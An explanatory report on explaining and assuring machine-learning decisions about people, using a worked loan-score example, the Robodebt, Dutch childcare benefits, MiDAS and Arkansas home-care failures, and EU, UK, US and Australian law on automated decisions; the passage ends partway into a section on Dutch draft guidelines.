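# Explaining machine learning decisions about people, and assuring that the models work as intended

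## What it means to explain an automated decision and to assure the model behind it

An automated decision is a decision about a person made wholly or partly by software. Lenders use such software to approve or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and public bodies to award benefits and plan care. Much of it now relies on machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past records instead of following one that an expert wrote.

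An organisation that uses machine learning to make decisions about people has two tasks that are easily confused. It has to explain its decisions to the people affected and to others entitled to ask. It also needs assurance, meaning evidence-based grounds for confidence that the system behaves as its designers intended.

### From a person's features to a decision

Most models of this kind come from supervised learning, which ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2022) describes as learning from labelled examples. (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is the UK's data protection regulator, and the Turing is the national institute for data science and AI.) A lender, for example, starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, which are pieces of information about the person such as income, and a target, which is the outcome the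 model should learn to predict. Here the target is whether the borrower missed a payment within a year. The training program adjusts the weight on each feature until the scores separate, as well as possible, the borrowers who missed a payment from those who did not. The lender then applies the same weights to new applicants, whose outcomes are not yet known.

Suppose that training produces this formula:

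score = 300 + (4 × income in thousands of pounds) − (60 × missed payments on record) − (1 × percentage of credit limit used)

A higher score means a lower estimated chance of trouble, and the lender approves anyone with 380 or more. An applicant earns £35,000, has one missed payment and uses 50% of her credit limit. Her score is 300 + 140 − 60 − 50 = 330, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant earns £40,000, has 0.5 missed payments and uses 40% of the limit, which gives 300 + 160 − 30 − 40 = 390. She is 60 points below the average applicant (20 from income, 30 from the missed payment and 10 from credit use) and 50 points short of approval.

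This is an interpretable model because a person can follow the whole calculation by hand. Many real models combine hundreds of features in ways that nobody can follow by hand, so their owners use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output.

The lender still has to turn the score into a decision, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define what would make that decision correct. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would keep up her payments and 0 otherwise. The lender would like to approve only applicants with $y = 1$, and to approve all of them, which they call the normatively correct decision. But the lender can't observe $y$ when it decides, so it relies on the applicant's features. Let $x$ be her true features and $p(x)$ the true probability that someone with those features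 keeps up the payments. The epistemically correct decision is then to approve when $p(x) > \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ reflects how much risk the lender will accept.

The lender doesn't know $p$ either, and it may have some of $x$ wrong. It approves when $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where $\hat{p}$ is the trained model's estimate and $\tilde{x}$ is the information in the lender's files. In the credit example, the score serves as $\hat{p}$ and 380 as $\tau$, except that the lender also approves a score of exactly 380. A refusal can be wrong because the file contains errors or because the model estimates badly. It can also be wrong when the file and the estimate are both accurate, because some people with poor odds of repaying do repay.

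The threshold differs from the weights because data can inform it but can't settle it. Freiesleben and colleagues treat it as an ethical choice about which mistakes to tolerate. With a threshold of 330, the lender would have approved our applicant and everyone else scoring between 330 and 380, but it would also have had more missed payments.

Finally, the lender may let the 330 trigger a refusal automatically, or pass the number to a member of staff who weighs it with other information. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute count both as AI decisions and hold that accountability should be the same for each, although some legal rights apply only when an organisation decides "solely" by automated means.

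### Transparency, explanation and justification

Suppose the lender states on its website that it uses a credit model, lists income, payment history and credit use as the model's inputs, and reports how well it predicted last year. This is transparency, which is worth having, but it doesn't explain why our applicant got 330.

The vocabulary in this area is not settled. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, says that transparency answers "what happened" in a system, explainability answers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability answers "why" it did, including what the output means to its user. Others make fewer distinctions. In *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data*, Brian Nougrères (2023), the UN's Special Rapporteur on privacy, treats transparency and explainability as separate principles and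 argues that affected people need both the data behind a decision and the logic that connects the data to the result. Without the logic, a person cannot tell whether the decision is correct, or defend herself if it isn't.

An explanation is an account of how this output came from these features. It can be easy to understand and still be false. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the requirement that the recipient understands the explanation from the requirement that the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output. Researchers often call the second property faithfulness. A letter telling our applicant that her income was too low would be clear but misleading, because even with the average income of £40,000 she would score 350 and still be refused.

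Justifying a decision means giving the reasons why it is right under the rules that apply. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* partly merges this with explanation, since it says the main aim of explaining is to justify a result to the person whose interests are at stake. It does ask for two kinds of material. "Outcome-based" explanations set out the reasoning in one case, and "process-based" explanations show that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly. But explaining and justifying should be more firmly distinguished. The formula completely explains the 330, but it doesn't show that one missed payment should cancel out £15,000 of income, as the weights of 60 and 4 imply. To defend that, the lender would need repayment data, its lending policy and the law on discrimination, none of which is in the formula.

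### Recourse and contestation

Our applicant will probably want to know what she can do now, which depends on whether she thinks the lender got it right.

If she accepts the decision, she wants recourse, which is a change in her circumstances that would bring a different answer next time. She needs 50 more points to reach 380. She could get exactly 50 by paying her credit balance down to zero, by earning £12,500 more, or by earning £5,000 more and cutting her credit use from 50% to 20%. Statements like these, about what would have had to differ for the decision to change, are called counterfactual explanations.

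If she thinks the decision is wrong, she wants contestation, which means challenging it and having the lender reverse it. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, an error that Freiesleben and colleagues say can occur in public records. Her true score is 390, and the lender should have approved her. Two other grounds for reversal that Freiesleben and colleagues accept are predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about her case, and evidence that the model's features leave out and that would overturn the result. All three grounds judge the decision by the lender's own standards. An applicant who argues that lenders should ignore credit use is disputing the standards themselves, and the framework does not cover that argument.

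"With no missed payments you would have scored 390" is useless as advice on recourse, because the applicant can't go back and make the payment. But it may be the most valuable sentence in the letter if it prompts her to check the record. A lender that offers only recourse advice assumes that its file is correct, and may lead someone to pay down a credit card because of a stranger's missed payment that was recorded in their file by mistake. The ICO lists "challenging a decision" and "changing behaviour" under the single heading of the reasons for a decision, but someone challenging a decision also needs to see the data behind it and know where it came from and which team can review the case.

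### Who needs an explanation, and what for

The affected person needs an explanation in ordinary language for the purposes just described. Other people need explanations too, often different from the one that serves the affected person.

The caseworker handling the file has to decide how far to rely on the score of 330 and then tell the applicant what happened. To do that, the caseworker needs to know what the score leaves out and whether the applicant resembles the people in the training data. Phillips and colleagues cover the second point in their principle of "knowledge limits", under which a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when its output is confident enough. If the lender trained its formula on salaried borrowers, a caseworker looking at a self-employed applicant with irregular income should know that.

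A manager answers for the model as a whole and is less concerned with any single score. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the central bank issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, recommends that development start from a clear statement of purpose, and it warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Our formula might predict missed loan payments very well and be a poor guide to who will make a reliable tenant or employee. The manager needs to understand the model's purpose and limits well enough to refuse when a colleague proposes the new use. (The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.)

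A regulator or outside auditor wants to know whether the lender complies with its obligations across all its applicants. A faithful explanation of a single refusal provides little evidence of that. They also need documentation, test results, and a way to compare what the lender tells people with what its system does. The people who build models use explanations too, to find faults.

A single explanation will rarely suit every reader. Phillips and colleagues point out that a detailed explanation can be accurate but useless to a lay reader, and that a short, clear one can leave out most of the process.

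### Assurance: verification and validation

Assuring a model involves what engineers call verification and validation. Verification checks whether the developers built the system according to its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was right for the job. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), which takes its definitions from the international quality standard ISO 9000, gives the example of a software provider that verifies a system against the client's specifications, and a buyer that validates whether the system meets its business needs. Unlike verification, validation requires knowledge of how the system will be used and by whom.

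In the credit example, verification starts by confirming that the software returns 330 for our applicant and that a score of exactly 380 leads to approval. Checking decisions alone can miss errors. If a programmer enters credit use as a fraction, 0.5 instead of 50, our applicant's score becomes 379.5 and the lender still refuses her, while the average applicant's score becomes 429.6 and the lender still approves. Both scores are wrong by about 40 or 50 points, but a tester who looked only at the two decisions would miss the error.

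Validation tests whether the formula, once correctly coded, serves the lender's real purpose. One question is whether people who score 390 miss fewer payments than people who score 330 among this year's applicants, and not just among the borrowers in the training data. Another is whether a missed payment within a year is the right target, if the lender also cares whether borrowers can afford the loan without hardship. The Federal Reserve recommends outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. But the lender can see only how approved borrowers turn out, not whether the applicants it refused would have paid, so its own records can't directly show that refusing our applicant was a mistake.

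Machine learning also blurs the line between the two questions. The 4 and the 60 came from the data, not from a specification. A developer can therefore verify the software around the weights, and whether the model reaches an agreed level of accuracy, but has no prior document to check each weight against. NIST adds that developers cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria, that formal verification of large models is generally infeasible, and that results become outdated as the world changes. Use of the terms also varies. The Federal Reserve uses "validation" for a broad review of a model's design, results and continued monitoring. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing evaluations, still invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

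Explanation and assurance can each succeed where the other fails. A lender can account for all 330 points and still be wrong because the missed payment was someone else's. Or it can check a complex model against ten years of repayments and find that it predicts well, but not know why the model gave this applicant that score.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Inquiries and court cases show in the most detail how a system failed and who knew about it, because investigators can demand documents and question witnesses. But they mostly cover disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often systems fail. Statutes and enforcement decisions establish what an organisation must disclose, but not whether the disclosure helps anyone.

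Mathematical proofs give the most general results about explanation methods. A theorem can rule out a particular use of a method for every model that meets the theorem's assumptions, though people may still dispute whether a given lender's model meets them. Computer tests are more concrete. Researchers can build a model whose workings they already know and check whether an explanation recovers them. Neither proofs nor computer tests involve anyone reading an explanation. Experiments with people measure whether recipients understand what they read, or whether a caseworker catches the model's mistakes, usually in less demanding conditions than a real job.

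Inspecting data and code can reveal errors such as a stranger's missed payment in an applicant's record or a fraction entered in place of a percentage, but it can't establish that the lender chose the right target. Audits examine systems in use, but only as far as the auditor's access allows. Surveys cover many more organisations but depend on what those organisations are willing to report. An assurance case draws on several of these methods. It states a claim about one system, such as that a formula is fit for deciding personal loans, and links each part of the claim to the evidence for it, so readers can see which parts lack evidence.

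## What inquiries and court cases found when automated decisions went wrong

Scrutiny of automated decisions has grown partly because several welfare systems failed badly and investigators then published what had happened. Four of these are Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits system, Michigan's MiDAS fraud system and an Arkansas algorithm that set hours of home care. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, while the others applied fixed rules that people had written.

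The rule-based systems are relevant to machine learning because fixed rules are easier to explain. An agency that doesn't explain a simple division to the people it affects is unlikely to do better with a model that has several hundred features. Much of what went wrong was also outside the calculation, in the records, notices and handling of complaints, which a machine learning model depends on too.

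### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover social security benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The law based a person's benefit on what she earned in each fortnight, but the department worked from tax office records, which might give only an employer's total for the year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets out how the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the department raised a debt.

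Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses his job, and correctly claims benefits for the other half. His employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software averages this to $500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, which assigns $6,500 of income to the months when he earned nothing, and the department asks him to pay back benefits. Averaging gives the right answer only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge said it should have been obvious to those in charge that many recipients have casual or intermittent work.

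The department had matched tax records more carefully before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay information. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week.

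Australia's Robodebt scheme told people very little. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push recipients online. People who logged on and confirmed their yearly total were not warned that the software would average it, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Many people never saw a letter. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says its client Deanna Amato lost her tax refund over a debt of $2,754 that she didn't know about, because the letters had gone to an old address. After she went to court, the government recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

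According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully demanded at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The judge referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. In June 2026 he approved a settlement worth up to $548.5 million, on top of $112 million from 2021. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. In 2015 the government expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

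People inside government knew about the fault from the start. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* says that lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of calculating payments would not change. When tribunal members later ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, the department corrected those individual cases but continued the practice. An outside law firm reached the same conclusion in a draft opinion in August 2018, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it.

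The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the software's rules and reported in April 2017 that he was satisfied it raised accurate debts "based on the available information". This was close to verification, since the debts did follow from the tax records and the rules. But his report left out whether the law allowed averaging, and ministers later cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings.

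The practice ended only with Amato's case, in November 2019. A fairly inexpensive test could have exposed the problem in 2015. The department had years of manually reviewed files, some with detailed pay records from employers, and could have run the averaging rule on them and counted how often the resulting debt was wrong. Instead, it launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilots, in which only about 40% of recipients had made contact.

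### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities, who administer childcare benefits, adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to pick out applications that were likely to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked from government documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The model included a self-learning algorithm, which changed its own workings as it gained experience. The model used Dutch citizenship as a feature and gave applicants without it higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The officials who used the scores could not see what information had produced them.

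The treatment of those parents then depended on law and policy. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, examined an "all or nothing" approach to repayment under laws with no hardship clause. A missing signature on a childcare contract could leave a family owing a large sum, payable at once. If officials decided that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, the parent could not arrange a payment plan. Officials also acted against whole groups of parents, accepting the risk of pursuing law-abiding ones. The administrative courts upheld the harsh approach to repayment until October 2019.

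According to Amnesty International, the Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, the authorities consistently refused to tell them. The National Ombudsman reported on several hundred of the families in 2017, the wider scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

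It is hard to establish how much of the harm the model caused. Amnesty International says it does not attribute all the harm to the discriminatory practices it describes. The parliamentary inquiry could not settle the question because risk profiles that used nationality were outside its remit. NL Times (2020) dates the treatment of parents as fraudsters to 2012, a year before the model came into use. The model probably influenced which parents came under suspicion, and the law and the officials determined how much those parents suffered.

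Anyone who read the list of features before launch would have found the citizenship question, but the authorities did not assess the human rights risks beforehand. Because the model kept changing, they would also have needed to keep comparing how it treated citizens and non-citizens while it was in use. Neither check would have removed the all-or-nothing repayments, which the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, did not reject until its rulings of October 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that a second parliamentary inquiry later warned that the same thing could happen again.

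### Michigan's MiDAS system

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether claimants had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015 it made fraud findings without a person checking them. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the state had reviewed some of them and found 93% of those to be wrong.

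Other figures differ. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit in which only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so that figure may overstate the error rate among everyone accused. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had examined that year, in a review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. These figures cover different groups of cases, and none gives an error rate for the whole system, but even in the group with the lowest figure, nearly half the accusations examined were false.

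Michigan charged people penalties of four times the amount in dispute, according to Government Technology, and collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds. Many of the accused faced bills of tens of thousands of dollars. In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them (FOX 17, 2016). Some people missed the deadline for an appeal because the notices were inadequate.

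The cause is still uncertain. Government Technology reported that a fault was suspected in the transfer of data from a 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS, but officials would neither confirm nor deny this. Records obtained by the publication show that the agency kept using MiDAS without human checks for more than a year after it should have known about the data problem. If the transfer was at fault, comparing a sample of transferred records with the originals would have revealed the problem before the first accusation. The appeals were a later warning, as the backlog of cases waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to an audit described by FOX 17 (2016).

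### Home care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state began to calculate the hours from an assessment, using a method called Resource Utilization Groups. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool". (The programme belongs to Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which the states run under federal rules.)

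In a case that reached the state's supreme court, plaintiffs with severe physical disabilities said that the switch had cut their hours of care by 43% on average, according to the case summary on Justia. That average covers only the plaintiffs. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change, which affected more than 7,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016).

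Litigation exposed errors in the software, but the rulings were based largely on procedure. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported that in May 2018 a state judge barred use of the algorithm until the department had properly adopted a rule for it, and had to repeat the order a week later. By then the programme served about 8,800 people. The judge was deciding whether the state had consulted the public properly, so the ruling doesn't establish how many of those people had the wrong number of hours. The state could have found out by running the algorithm alongside the nurses for a few months before relying on it, and checking the case of everyone whose hours would have dropped sharply.

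### Where the faults lay

The technical faults have little in common. In Michigan the suspected fault is in the data, while in Arkansas the code contained errors. Robodebt also had bugs that sometimes deleted income people had declared, or counted earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match. But even without those bugs it would have produced false debts, because it estimated fortnightly income from yearly totals. The Dutch model used a feature that it should never have included.

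In two of the cases, the systems' financial aims did more damage than their code. Robodebt's savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and the Dutch tax authorities had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for their fraud detection. Both agencies therefore stood to gain when people did not contest false accusations.

In all four cases, the people affected could not find out how the agency had reached its decision, and the agency carried on after it had good reason to stop. Outside oversight often failed too. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the preface to the Robodebt report, in which the commissioner names four oversight bodies that did nothing to hinder the scheme.

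### Would explanations have prevented the harm?

Inquiries into these failures tend to recommend more explanation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments describe their automated processes in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also recommended a clear route to review and a body with the power to audit such systems. The cases support these recommendations, but they don't support the claim that explaining each decision to the person affected would have prevented the harm.

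In Australia, the man in the example would have known exactly what to object to if he had received a letter that said "we divided your yearly income by 26". Journalists and lawyers would also have had the method in writing from the first week. But the man would still have needed old payslips, and people like Amato would not have received the letter. The officials who could have stopped the scheme already had an explanation, which lawyers had given them in 2014.

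If Dutch parents had been told that a signature was missing, they could have supplied it or shown that the mistake was innocent, but under the all-or-nothing rules some would still have owed the full amount. Explaining the risk scores could have done more to address the discrimination, because officials or auditors who saw citizenship among the reasons for a score could have challenged its use.

Individual explanations would probably have helped most in Michigan. People can often recognise false records about themselves, as the loan applicant could with a stranger's missed payment in her file. An accusation that listed the dates and earnings behind it would have let people answer in time. But at least 20,000 people would still each have had to correct errors that the agency could have looked for at the source.

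In Arkansas, disclosure helped lawyers and judges stop the cuts. Few recipients could have found a software error from a letter themselves, however well the state had written it.

Better explanations would probably have shortened all four episodes. But an explanation comes after the decision, and someone with the power to stop the system has to act on the complaints that follow. Testing and legal review before launch could have prevented the first wrong decision.

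### How far the cases generalise

Four disasters can't show how often automated decisions fail. Estimating that would require counting all comparable systems, including those that work well, but inquiries investigate systems that went wrong. Failures that never reach an inquiry or a court are also missing, especially where the people affected have no lawyer. All four cases come from public welfare, where parliaments, auditors and courts have some power to make agencies answer questions, so they provide little evidence about how lenders or employers perform. Studies by outside auditors of welfare-fraud models in ordinary use supply some of the missing evidence.

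Even a thorough court case can miss important evidence. In 2021 a Federal Court of Australia judge saw little evidence that officials knew Robodebt was unlawful, and preferred to believe in "a stuff-up" over a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered many thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Those documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and led to the much larger settlement of 2026.

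### The comparison with human decisions

A defender of automation can fairly object that people also make mistakes and can't always explain their decisions. Federal officials took this view in Arkansas. When the state judge barred the algorithm, one of them refused to let the state go back to nurses' discretion, calling it a "subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Two nurses might give the same person different hours without being able to say exactly why. A program gives the same answer to the same inputs, and a tester can run it on thousands of past cases in an afternoon, far more than a nurse could assess in that time.

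Opacity alone doesn't make software worse than people. People also caused much of the injustice in these cases. Dutch judges upheld the repayments, and Australian officials misled the Ombudsman. But none of the four cases includes a measurement of how often the earlier human decisions were wrong, so they can't show whether the software or the people were more accurate. In Arkansas, a fall in care hours might mean that the algorithm was too strict or that the nurses had been generous.

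Automated decisions differ most clearly from officers' decisions in scale. Australian officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and Robodebt sent out that many notifications in a week. A mistaken rule in software applies to everyone at once, while a careless officer harms the people on her own files, and colleagues who work differently may notice. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission thought that automation could improve government services if done well, but warned that more sophisticated AI could do even greater harm because of its speed and scale, and because its failures would be harder to trace.

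The usual remedy is to have a person review automated decisions, but reviewers may not be able to see the reasons for them. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Michigan kept MiDAS but in 2015 began requiring staff to verify its fraud findings. In the Dutch system, officials were involved throughout, but they couldn't see why the model had flagged the parents they were investigating.

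## What the law requires organisations to explain, and how it has been enforced

Laws in many countries require lenders, employers and public bodies to give people some information about automated decisions. Finding out whether that information helps requires testing it with real readers.

### The main duties in December 2026

Three laws overlap in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to all kinds of personal data since 2018. The new Consumer Credit Directive covers consumer loans, and the AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and lending. Britain, the United States and Australia have their own rules.

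| Law | When it applies | What the organisation must tell people | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and what the decision means for her | Ask for human intervention, give her view, contest the decision |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18, from 20 November 2026 | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | Give her view, ask for a review of the assessment and the decision |
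| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation relies on a high-risk system for a significant decision that the person thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | What part the system played, and the main elements of the decision | Article 86 adds no right of review |
| UK: UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and, on request, its logic | Make representations, obtain human intervention, contest the decision |
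| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act | A lender refuses credit, with or without software | The specific main reasons, and the source of any credit report it used | Get a free copy of the report and dispute errors |
| Australia: Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | A computer program makes, or helps make, decisions that significantly affect people | General information in a privacy policy | The duty adds no right to have one's own decision explained |

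Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to a ban than to a right to an explanation. An organisation can leave a significant decision to software only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented, according to *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. But the ban does not apply if our lender's caseworker really weighs the 330 against other information, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated.

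The Consumer Credit Directive has a much lower threshold, because it requires only that automated processing be involved. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) points out that the directive also requires much more detail than the GDPR. Because it is a directive, it takes effect through each member state's own laws.

It is less clear whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a later chapter and isn't among the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*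 (2026), an independent guide to the amendment. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August. But it covers only decisions that rest on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so an employer could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

The date matters less to lenders because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces Article 86 in credit scoring.

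Britain's 2025 Act loosened the ban on solely automated decisions but kept the safeguards. An organisation can rely on most of the usual legal grounds for these decisions, with stricter conditions if it uses specially protected data such as health records. The European Commission proposed a change in a similar direction in November 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations can automate decisions.

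The American duty is older and doesn't depend on automation. A lender that refuses credit has to give specific reasons, and "you did not reach the qualifying score" isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulations lets a lender choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average applicant's. Our applicant fell short on all three factors, so her notice would list missed payments, income and credit use. The lender wouldn't have to tell her that a clean payment record would have been enough on its own, or that an average income would not. But the notice would name the agency that supplied the credit report and explain how to dispute it, which could be more useful to her than the reasons if the missed payment belongs to a stranger. California will go further. In 2027, according to Bauer and colleagues, businesses there will have to give notice before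 they use automated decision-making, offer an opt-out and allow appeals.

Australia's new transparency duty sets out what a privacy policy must include, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator.

### When a score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from agencies such as Germany's SCHUFA, which calculates them and sells them to banks and other businesses. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, which ruled in December 2023.

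Article 22 applies only to a decision that software alone makes and that significantly affects the person. Nobody seriously disputed that software had produced the score, and the court found the effect significant because a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The court also interpreted "decision" broadly, holding that calculating a score counts as one if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract (quoted in Górski).

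The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

Suppose an agency calculates our applicant's score as 330 and the lender automatically refuses everyone below 380. Under the ruling, the agency has made an automated decision about her and has to explain it. If the lender's staff regularly approve people who score 330, it is less clear whether the ruling applies, because the court didn't say how often a business must follow the score before it "draws strongly" on it. The ruling also leaves part of the decision with the lender, because the agency can explain the score but the lender chose the cutoff of 380.

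Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other scoring systems. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on people before visiting their homes.

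### What the explanation has to contain

The second ruling began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. Bauer and colleagues add that she later obtained a score showing very good credit standing, but still couldn't get a clear account of how the agency had produced the earlier one. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or to explain adequately why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing this judgment didn't know exactly what to order, so it asked the EU court.

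The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It suggests that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to do this, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible to most people.

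Our lender's formula is an awkward case for that last point because it has only three features, and a patient applicant could work through it with a calculator. But the formula alone doesn't show her which data the lender entered. She needs to see "one missed payment" next to the 60. Otherwise she will calculate her score without the stranger's debt, get 390 and not know why the lender refused her.

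The words "actually applied" also matter because a general description of a model can mislead an individual applicant. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian administrative court had earlier accepted explanations that gave only a model's overall weights. In our example, income adds 160 points to the average applicant's score and missed payments subtract 30, so a general description would make income look like the main influence. But our applicant's missed payment accounts for half of the 60 points that separate her from the average, so she needs an explanation of her own case.

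An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the organisation's interests against the person's. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

A useful explanation of a simple model can reveal the parts of it that are meant to be secret. If the lender tells our applicant that she scored 330, needed 380 and would have reached it with another £12,500 of income, she can divide 50 by 12.5 to find that each extra £1,000 is worth four points. A few more applicants could work out the rest. Bauer and colleagues think the ruling could in principle require disclosure even of a model's learned weights, if this would help the person understand or contest the result. They also expect credit agencies to assume that anything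 they tell one customer won't stay confidential for long.

### The Dutch regulator's draft guidelines

In April 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority published a 31-page draft of guidelines on how to meet these duties. It took comments until 26 May and planned to refine the text afterwards. The draft shows how one active regulator reads the GDPR, but a court could read it differently.

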